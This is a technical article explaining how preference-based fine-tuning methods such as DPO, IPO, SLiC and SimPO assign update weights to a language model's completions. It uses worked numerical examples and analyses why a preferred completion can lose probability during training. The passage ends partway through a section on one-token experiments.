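# How preference-based fine-tuning divides credit among a language model's completions

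## How feedback becomes a training update

Developers use preference-based fine-tuning, a late stage in training a large language model, to make the answers people prefer more probable and the answers they reject less probable. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Those earlier stages don't give the model examples of text to avoid. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the early recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 example answers, then human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

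People judge a model's answer as a whole, but a training step makes tiny changes to billions of parameters. Every method therefore needs a rule for turning judgments into parameter changes. The rules in use differ mainly in how much they raise or lower the probability of each answer.

### The probability of a completion

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The full text that results is a completion, $y$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

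$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where the system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is this probability distribution over completions.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates preference data with a student writing to a professor about a late assignment. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the preferred advice is "Apologise and explain" and the dispreferred advice is "Apologise and lie", with each word counting as one token. If the model gives "Apologise" a probability of 0.5, "and" 0.8 and "explain" 0.25, the first completion has a probability of 0.10. If it gives "lie" a probability of 0.05, the second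 completion has a probability of 0.02.

Training uses logarithms because they turn the product of token probabilities into a sum over tokens. The gradient of the log-probability, written $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is a list with one number for each parameter. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the completion's log-probability fastest. A small step in the opposite direction makes the completion less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible completions sum to one, raising the probability of one completion lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount.

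### From judgements to rewards

The usual raw material is the preference pair: two completions of the same prompt, with a label from a person (or from another model acting as judge) that marks the better one. To get numbers out of such labels, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each completion a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge picks the preferred completion $y_w$ over the dispreferred completion $y_l$ at

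$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two completions have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either one. If one leads by 2, the judge picks it about 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, called the margin, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it.

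A reward model is a language model with a new output layer that returns one such score for a prompt and a completion. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ over the collected pairs. It can then score a single completion that no human has read. The label in each pair records which completion won, but not by how much. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the strength of the preference to this loss. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

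A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that trains against it for long enough drifts towards text that scores well without being good. The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

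The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, work out what the penalty does to a single update. Differentiating it produces two terms. One of them vanishes because probabilities always sum to one, and the other folds into the reward, so that a completion counts for

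$$r(x,y) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts about 0.07 from the reward of a completion that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model, and adds the same amount to the reward of one that has become half as likely. The penalty thus corrects each completion's score separately.

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the judge. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against its tests, and returns a verifiable reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training on such rewards has become a separate stage. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, as using about a million preference pairs and then verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. He also notes that many training runs for reasoning drop the KL penalty.

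### The update template

All of these signals enter the model through the same kind of step. For a batch of completions $y_1, y_2, \dots$ to prompts $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the change in the parameters follows

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i w_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The number $w_i$ is the update weight of completion $i$. A positive weight raises the completion's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero leaves the completion out of the update. Wang and colleagues call this weight the gradient coefficient and write pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and various reinforcement learning methods in terms of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already described much the same scheme, in which an algorithm computes the coefficient from data and a reward signal.

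Simple cases show how much the weight alone decides. In supervised fine-tuning every example has a weight of 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples several answers and trains on the correct ones, gives correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, so failures teach the model nothing directly. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, uses the reward itself as the weight, and most modern versions first subtract a baseline, a reference level of reward for the prompt:

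$$w_i = r(x,y_i) - b(x)$$

A completion's advantage is how much better it did than the baseline. RLOO, GRPO and PPO estimate advantages in different ways. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It scores completions by the policy's own probabilities and gives the two completions in a pair weights of equal size and opposite sign. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) added DPO to an earlier unified table of update weights that had omitted it, with a plus-or-minus sign in the advantage column.

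The template does not specify which completions go into the sum. On-policy training uses completions sampled from the current policy. Off-policy training uses completions from another model or an older version of the policy, and a fixed dataset of preference pairs is the extreme case. This choice affects how credit adds up, because under on-policy sampling a completion's total weight depends partly on how often the policy produces it. In the student's example, the policy would produce "Apologise and explain" five times as often as "Apologise and lie", so even a large negative weight on the lie would rarely be applied. In a dataset that contains the pair once, each completion appears once per pass, however unlikely the policy is to write it.

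The completions in real preference datasets can be very different from what the policy being trained would generate. Lambert cites the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, where the preferred completions came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Policy-gradient methods are derived for samples from the current policy, but most implementations take several steps on each batch, so the later steps use samples from a slightly older version of the policy.

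### Three levels of credit

The problem of setting the weights has an old name in reinforcement learning, credit assignment. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) defines it as the question of how a training signal should reach the individual decisions that produced it. For a language model each token is such a decision, while the signal usually arrives once, at the end. The template therefore has a finer form, with a separate weight for each token:

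$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i \sum_t w_{i,t} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Methods set $w_{i,t}$ at one of three levels of detail. The coarsest methods compute one number per pair and apply it with a plus sign to every token of the preferred completion and a minus sign to every token of the dispreferred one. Others compute a separate number for each completion and apply it to all of that completion's tokens. The finest methods compute separate numbers for single tokens, or for steps such as the lines of a mathematical solution.

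To see the difference, suppose a reward model scores "Apologise and explain" at 1.5 and "Apologise and lie" at −0.5, and the policy's answers to this prompt average 1.0. The advantages are then +0.5 and −1.5. Suppose also that a pairwise method gives the pair a strength of 0.5, and that answers beginning with "Apologise and" also average 1.0, so the opening by itself is neither good nor bad.

| Level of credit | Weights on "Apologise / and / explain" | Weights on "Apologise / and / lie" | Net weight on the shared opening |
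|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per pair | +0.5 / +0.5 / +0.5 | −0.5 / −0.5 / −0.5 | 0 |
| One weight per completion | +0.5 / +0.5 / +0.5 | −1.5 / −1.5 / −1.5 | −1.0 |
| One weight per token | 0 / 0 / +0.5 | 0 / 0 / −1.5 | 0 |

The two completions share their first two words, and the gradient for those words is identical in both, so under the pairwise rule their updates cancel exactly. If the two texts had begun differently, every word of the dispreferred one would have taken a negative weight, harmless or not. The per-completion rule gives the shared opening a net weight of −1.0, so this step makes the model less likely to apologise because one of the two completions goes on to recommend a lie. Over many on-policy samples such errors average out, since good continuations of the same opening are more common than bad ones, but they still add noise, which slows learning.

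Giving each token its own weight would avoid the error, but no one knows what the weights should be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long completion receives one final reward, it remains hard to tell which tokens caused the success or failure. The zeros in the table's last row come from an estimate of how well answers with this opening tend to turn out. A real training run has to get that estimate from a second trained network or from extra samples, which requires more computation and introduces errors.

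### Equal weights and unequal changes

Pairwise methods give the two completions of a pair weights of equal magnitude in the template, but one completion's probability does not necessarily rise by as much as the other's falls.

The last word of the example shows this. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate token and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If a model's logits can move freely, one step of size 1 with weights of +0.5 on "explain" and −0.5 on "lie" raises the logit of "explain" by exactly 0.5 and lowers that of "lie" by exactly 0.5. The probability of "explain" then rises from 0.25 to about 0.36, and that of "lie" falls from 0.05 to about 0.027. The probability of "explain" changes by almost five times as much, but the log probability of "lie" changes more, falling by 0.63 while that of "explain" rises by 0.37.

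In a real network the logits cannot move freely. All completions share the same parameters, so a push on one text shifts others, including its partner in the pair. The optimiser, which applies the gradient, also rescales each parameter's change. The size of the gradient varies from token to token as well. A token that already has a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so its gradient is close to zero whatever the weight. The derivation by Wang and colleagues shows that DPO gives every token in a completion the same weight, and that the differences between tokens come from the network and their current probabilities. Lambert writes that under DPO-type losses each token receives a different gradient according to its contribution to the margin, but this does not mean that DPO judges which tokens are important. Both completions can even lose probability, the dispreferred one faster,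 which Lambert describes as a frequent result of such training.

### Evidence from verifiable rewards

Much of the recent work on advantages concerns verifiable rewards and makes little use of preference data. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment for language models up to July 2026 and counts 56 methods whose main contribution is a new way of distributing credit. Of these, 21 address reasoning tasks, 31 address agents that act over many turns (some also address reasoning), and 4 address systems of several agents. In most of these settings, the reward comes from a final check of whether the answer is correct or the task succeeded.

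The template works with rewards from any source, because an advantage is a difference between rewards. This is a reason to expect some transfer, but there are also reasons against it. A correct answer is correct however the model reached it, whereas a reward model's score is a guess that the policy can learn to exploit. A method that follows the reward more efficiently may therefore reach the reward model's mistakes sooner. Binary checks also often give several completions the same reward. A reward model almost never does, so even meaningless differences in its scores turn into update weights.

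Completion length also matters. Zhang gives about 500 tokens as the typical length of a completion in early preference training, compared with an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Zhang considers giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. A method that is useful because it finds the decisive step in a 23,000-token proof has much less to find in a three-paragraph reply to a student.

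## The pairwise update and its equal and opposite weights

Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant. DPO keeps the older goal of high reward with a penalty for drift from a reference model, but needs no new samples during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact solution to that objective and turns it into a loss that needs only pairs of preferred and rejected completions. The form of this loss gives the two completions in each pair equal and opposite weights.

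### From the penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Dividing the objective $J(\theta)$ by $-\beta$ turns the search for the highest penalised reward into a search for the lowest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution over completions:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

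The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the expression above equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, minimizing the expression means minimizing the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

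The best policy is the reference model with each completion's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. In the student's example, the reference model writes "Apologise and explain" five times as often as "Apologise and lie", and its reward is higher by 2. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies that ratio by $e^2$, which raises it from 5 to about 37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the policy almost never writes the lie.

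Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the shared term cancels. What remains for each completion is its implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, with the policy in training now standing in for the optimum. Putting implicit rewards into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

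$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model share the same optimum if the reward-model loss has a minimum. The loss on a pair that appears only once in the data, with one label, has no minimum when taken alone, because a wider margin always lowers it further. Many preference datasets consist mostly of such pairs.

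### Differentiating the loss

The chain rule gives the gradient in two steps. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ equals $\sigma(-m)$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)}\, \nabla_\theta m = -\sigma(-m)\, \nabla_\theta m$$

The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out of the gradient of the margin:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

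Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. The change is therefore proportional to

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

In the update template, the preferred completion has a weight of $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the dispreferred one $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two completions inside the sigmoid, which would make the weight grow as the model gets the pair right. The paper's main text and Lambert's derivation have the correct order.

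Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, and the policy has already made progress on a pair. The log-ratio of the preferred completion is +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the reference model's probability. The log-ratio of the dispreferred completion is −1, so the policy gives it about 0.37 times the reference model's probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin is 0.3. Since $\sigma(-0.3)$ is about 0.426, the weights are +0.043 and −0.043. If the log-ratios are swapped, the margin is −0.3 and the weights grow to +0.057 and −0.057.

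| Log-ratio of preferred | Log-ratio of dispreferred | Margin | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.050 / −0.050 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | +0.043 / −0.043 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | +0.057 / −0.057 |
| −7 | −10 | 0.3 | +0.043 / −0.043 |
| +14 | −8 | 2.2 | +0.010 / −0.010 |

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair begins in the table's top row, with a weight of half $\beta$. The weight then falls slowly. It drops to 0.010 only when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 22, which multiplies the odds between the completions by more than three billion. Small shifts per token can produce a gap this large because log-probabilities add up over tokens. For two completions of 200 tokens, an average shift of 0.11 per token is enough.

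A larger $\beta$ makes the weight shrink sooner. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation. At that value, the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −1 has a margin of 1.5 and a weight of about 0.09, down 64% from its starting value of 0.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same log-ratios reduce the weight by only 15%.

### What moves the weight and what does not

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the policy gets better at separating the pair. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, which gave every pair a constant weight, and found that the model could degenerate. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, a constant weight can keep pushing down the log-probability of the dispreferred completion indefinitely.

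Separation here means change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred completion a probability of 0.02 and the dispreferred one 0.10, and training has moved them to 0.04 and 0.08. The margin is now positive, at about 0.09, and the weight has dropped slightly below its starting value. But the policy is still twice as likely to write the dispreferred completion. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a similar mismatch after DPO training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin, the preferred completion had the lower average log-probability per token.

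The weight does not depend on how much better the preferred completion is. A pair with rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 and a pair with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 have the same weights if the model's margin is the same on both, because each label records only the winner. Lambert writes that DPO treats every pair with equal weight, which is true of the labels, but the coefficient varies with the margin. Several later methods make the weight depend on the size of the reward gap.

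Repeated judgements can supply some of the missing information. Suppose ten people compare completions A and B, and eight choose A. A then appears as the winner in eight copies of the pair and as the loser in two. If $m$ is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, the average weight on A is

$$\beta\,\big[0.8\,\sigma(-m) - 0.2\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

The weight on A reaches zero at a margin of about 1.39, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 80% of judges choose A. With a single judge, there is no opposing term, so the weight on A stays positive however wide the margin becomes.

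Absolute quality has no effect on the weight either. If both completions advise the student to lie and one does so more politely, DPO pushes up the more polite one, and if both are excellent, it still pushes down the slightly weaker one. A method that computes a separate advantage for each completion can push down both of the completions that advise lying. If their rewards are −0.5 and −1.5 and the baseline is 1.0, their advantages are −1.5 and −2.5, so the update pushes both down.

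### Equal weights and unequal force

The force on a completion is its weight multiplied by its gradient, and the two gradients in a pair usually differ in size. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small DPO step does to each log-probability. Writing $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the two gradients and $\eta$ for the step size, they obtain

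$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-m)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

The norm $\lVert g \rVert$ is the size of a gradient, and the product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much the two gradients align. The product is zero if they are unrelated. In that case, with $\lVert g_w \rVert = 3$ and $\lVert g_l \rVert = 4$, equal and opposite weights raise the preferred completion's log-probability in proportion to 9 and lower the dispreferred one's in proportion to 16. When the gradients align strongly, the preferred completion can also lose probability.

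Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred completion often has the larger gradient norm. This may be partly because training makes the dispreferred tokens less probable, which tends to enlarge their gradients. They also identify a case, far from ordinary completions, in which the two norms are exactly equal, so the equal weights give both completions contributions to the update of the same size. In this case, each completion is a single token, only the model's last layer is trainable, and the model initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidates that includes both tokens.

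Length adds to the imbalance, because DPO applies the same weight to every token of a completion. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, each token has a weight of +0.05 in the preferred completion and −0.05 in the dispreferred one. If the preferred completion has 100 tokens and the dispreferred one has 200, the weights total +5 and −10. Doubling a completion's length doubles the squared norm of its summed gradient if the token gradients are unrelated and of similar size, and quadruples it if they all point the same way.

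### Three other pairwise losses

Like DPO, any loss that depends on the policy only through $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ gives the two completions equal and opposite weights, because raising one log-probability by a small amount changes the difference exactly as much as lowering the other by the same amount. The weights become unequal in size if the loss scales the two log-probabilities differently or adds a term for only one of them.

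The table compares DPO with IPO, SLiC and SimPO. $h$ is the gap between the two log-ratios, so DPO's margin is $\beta h$. $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the completions in tokens, and $s$ is SimPO's margin. The developer chooses $\beta$, $\tau$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$.

| Loss | Weight on preferred | Weight on dispreferred | Equal and opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | Yes |
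| IPO | $+2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - h\right)$ | $-2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - h\right)$ | Yes, with signs reversed past the target |
| SLiC, pair term | +1 until the gap reaches $\delta$, then 0 | −1 until the gap reaches $\delta$, then 0 | Yes |
| SimPO | $+\frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | $-\frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma(\gamma - s)$ | Only at equal lengths |

**IPO.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed Identity Preference Optimization for pairs whose label never varies. DPO's weight on such a pair shrinks but never reaches zero, so in theory training drives the dispreferred completion's probability to zero at any $\beta$. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a definite target:

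$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the drift penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. The pair from the DPO example has a gap of 3, which gives weights of +4 and −4. If the gap grows to 7, the weights become −4 and +4, and IPO pushes the preferred completion down and the dispreferred one up until the gap returns to 5. These weights are much larger than DPO's, but adjusting the learning rate can compensate for a constant factor. The more important difference is the change of sign, since DPO never acts to narrow the gap.

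The IPO paper tested its method on toy problems without a language model. In one, the policy chose among three actions that the data ranked consistently. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top action at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the uniform starting policy when the penalty was strong. IPO's advantage did not clearly carry over to chat models. Meng and colleagues tuned both methods in four training setups and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a baseline's. DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in all four setups.

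IPO's target is also relative to the reference model. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, IPO moves the policy's log-ratio between the preferred and dispreferred completions toward the reference model's log-ratio plus the constant $1/(2\tau)$. If the reference model favours the dispreferred completion by a log-ratio of 8 and the constant is 5, both weights reach zero while the policy still favours that completion by a log-ratio of 3, which makes it about 20 times as probable as the preferred one.

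Whether IPO's two weights are equal in size depends on the implementation. Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a widely used training library, averages log-probabilities over tokens in its version of IPO, and that IPO's creators later reported better results with averaging. Averaging divides each weight by the length of its completion, so the weights are equal in size only when both completions have the same length.

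**SLiC.** Sequence Likelihood Calibration applies a fixed push to a pair until the gap is wide enough. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted it to human preferences with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

Here the gap is between the policy's own log-probabilities, with no reference model. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1. In the student's example, the probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 give a gap of 1.6, which is above $\delta$, so the pair contributes nothing. If the probabilities were reversed, the weights would be +1 and −1 until the gap reached 1.

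The term with $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to its starting point by raising the probability of a target text. That text can be an example answer from supervised fine-tuning, in which case the pair's weights remain equal and opposite. It can also be the best of several completions sampled from the model. If the sampled target is the pair's preferred completion, the weights become $1+\lambda$ and −1. Zhao and colleagues tested both choices on summaries of Reddit posts, using a ranking model to compare them with human-written summaries. The policy trained with fine-tuning targets won 86.2% of comparisons and the one trained with sampled targets won 85.5%, so the choice made little difference on this task.

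**SimPO.** Meng and colleagues removed the reference model and scored each completion by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s - \gamma), \qquad s = \frac{\beta}{n_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The SimPO paper recommends a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a target margin $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The target margin keeps the weight high for longer. At $s = 0$, the sigmoid factor is 0.5 without it and 0.73 with $\gamma = 1$. Unlike IPO, SimPO does not push a pair's margin back down once it passes the target.

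Suppose that SimPO is used with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, that the preferred completion has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and that the dispreferred one has 200 tokens with an average of −0.6. The margin is 0.2 and the sigmoid factor is 0.69. Each preferred token has a weight of +0.0138 and each dispreferred token has a weight of −0.0069, so the weights sum to +1.38 and −1.38. SimPO thus gives both completions totals of the same size, whereas DPO gives every token a weight of the same size, so the longer completion has the larger total.

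Meng and colleagues introduced the division by length because longer texts have lower summed log-probabilities. Without a reference model to offset this, a loss on sums must inflate the probability of a long preferred completion before it can outscore a short rejected one. SLiC is vulnerable to the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained it directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, its own summaries kept getting longer. But they suspected this was because the other models' summaries were unlike their own model's output.

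Removing the division by length from SimPO lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. The models trained without it produced long, repetitive text. This is strong evidence that a reference-free loss needs to account for length, but weaker evidence about the balance of the two weights, because removing the division also changes the margin, which changes the strength of the whole update.

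## Why the preferred completion can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it falls whenever the gap widens, even if both completions become less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred completion, "Apologise and explain", from 0.10 to 0.05, and that of the rejected one, "Apologise and lie", from 0.02 to 0.005. The ratio between them rises from 5 to 10 and the loss falls, but the model is now half as likely to produce the preferred completion.

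Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred completions when training has lowered the preference loss. The term also applies to a single pair whose preferred completion has lost probability. Equal and opposite weights allow such a fall, but it can occur only if the probabilities of the two completions also depend on shared parameters.

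### One step on one pair

A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$ is the step size times the update weight. Taking the dot product of this step with each completion's gradient gives the formulas of Yuan and colleagues: the preferred log-probability changes by about $C(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l)$ and the dispreferred one by about $C(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2)$. They call this gradient entanglement because each completion's change depends on the other's gradient. The gap between the two log-probabilities changes by about $C\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. A small step therefore never narrows the gap, but whether each completion becomes more or less likely depends on $g_w \cdot g_l$.

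| Size of $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls faster |
| Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | Rises faster | Rises |

The product cannot exceed both squared norms, so a small step never lowers the preferred completion while raising the dispreferred one.

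For a model with two parameters, let $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (1.5, 1)$. The squared norms are 1 and 3.25, and the inner product is 1.5. In units of $C$, the log-probability of the preferred completion changes by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and that of the dispreferred one by $1.5 - 3.25 = -1.75$, so the gap still grows by 1.25. The step is $(-0.5, -1)$. Raising the first parameter would make both completions more likely, but it would have a larger effect on the dispreferred one, so the step lowers that parameter and makes the preferred completion less likely too.

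For the preferred completion to become less likely, the dispreferred completion's gradient must be longer than the preferred one's, however closely the two align. If they have the same length, their inner product cannot exceed either squared norm, so the preferred completion cannot become less likely. The less the gradients align, the longer the dispreferred one must be. If it is 25% longer, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed 0.8. In the example, the preferred completion would have become more likely if its weight had been more than 1.5 times that of the dispreferred one. Several remedies that alter the loss work by giving the preferred completion more relative weight.

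Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries that people compared. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred summaries tended to fall. Under IPO and SimPO, their average log-probabilities per token also tended to fall.

### What shared parameters add

A model without shared parameters would behave differently. Imagine a policy that stores one free logit for every possible completion and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, the function that exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. Raising one completion's log-probability means raising its own logit and lowering all the others a little. In the difference $g_w - g_l$ these side effects cancel, leaving $+1$ on the preferred completion's logit and $-1$ on the dispreferred one's. To first order,

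$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx -C\,(1 + \pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l))$$

The preferred completion's change is positive whenever its probability is below one. With the student's probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the preferred completion gains $0.92C$ and the lie loses $1.08C$. The same equal and opposite weights lowered the probabilities of both completions in the two-parameter model, but here they always move them in the intended directions.

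When training uses many pairs, one completion may win some comparisons and lose others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule that a training step makes such a completion more likely if its share of wins in the data is higher than the share the model predicts. The formula contains only the completion's own gradient, so it leaves out any influence between completions. The paper's experiments show that influence. After one step on a single pair, the preferred completion became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely and most others were nearly unchanged, but a text similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. One step on a whole batch of pairs made many of the preferred completions less likely.

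The two completions in a pair also affect each other. Suppose the preferred completion is "Apologise and explain today" and the rejected one is "Apologise and lie today". The update raises the probability of "today" after "explain" and lowers it after "lie". Because the two contexts are so similar, each change carries over to the other. If the model already gives "today" a higher probability after "explain" than after "lie", the upward gradient is smaller than the downward one, and "today" becomes less likely even in the preferred completion.

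For example, suppose the shared word has a probability of 0.9 after "explain" and 0.6 after "lie", with a single alternative word in each case, and the pushes carry over fully. In units of $C$, the free-logit formula gives "explain" a gain of $1 - 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.80$ in log-probability. The shared word after it loses 0.06. Fourteen such words would more than cancel the gain, so the preferred completion would become less likely even though the one word that made it better became more likely.

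Yuan and colleagues prove that, under this kind of assumption, the words two completions share after the point where they differ lose probability. They tested this result on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with the task of labelling the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more likely during DPO. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the correct one became less likely, and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

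### One-word answers that turn into their opposites

Razin and colleagues found large falls in the preferred answer's probability even with one-word answers, which Yuan and colleagues' result might suggest are safe. They used the Persona dataset, where each prompt contains a statement and the model replies with one token to say whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one pass, then ran DPO on a single, randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten such prompts.

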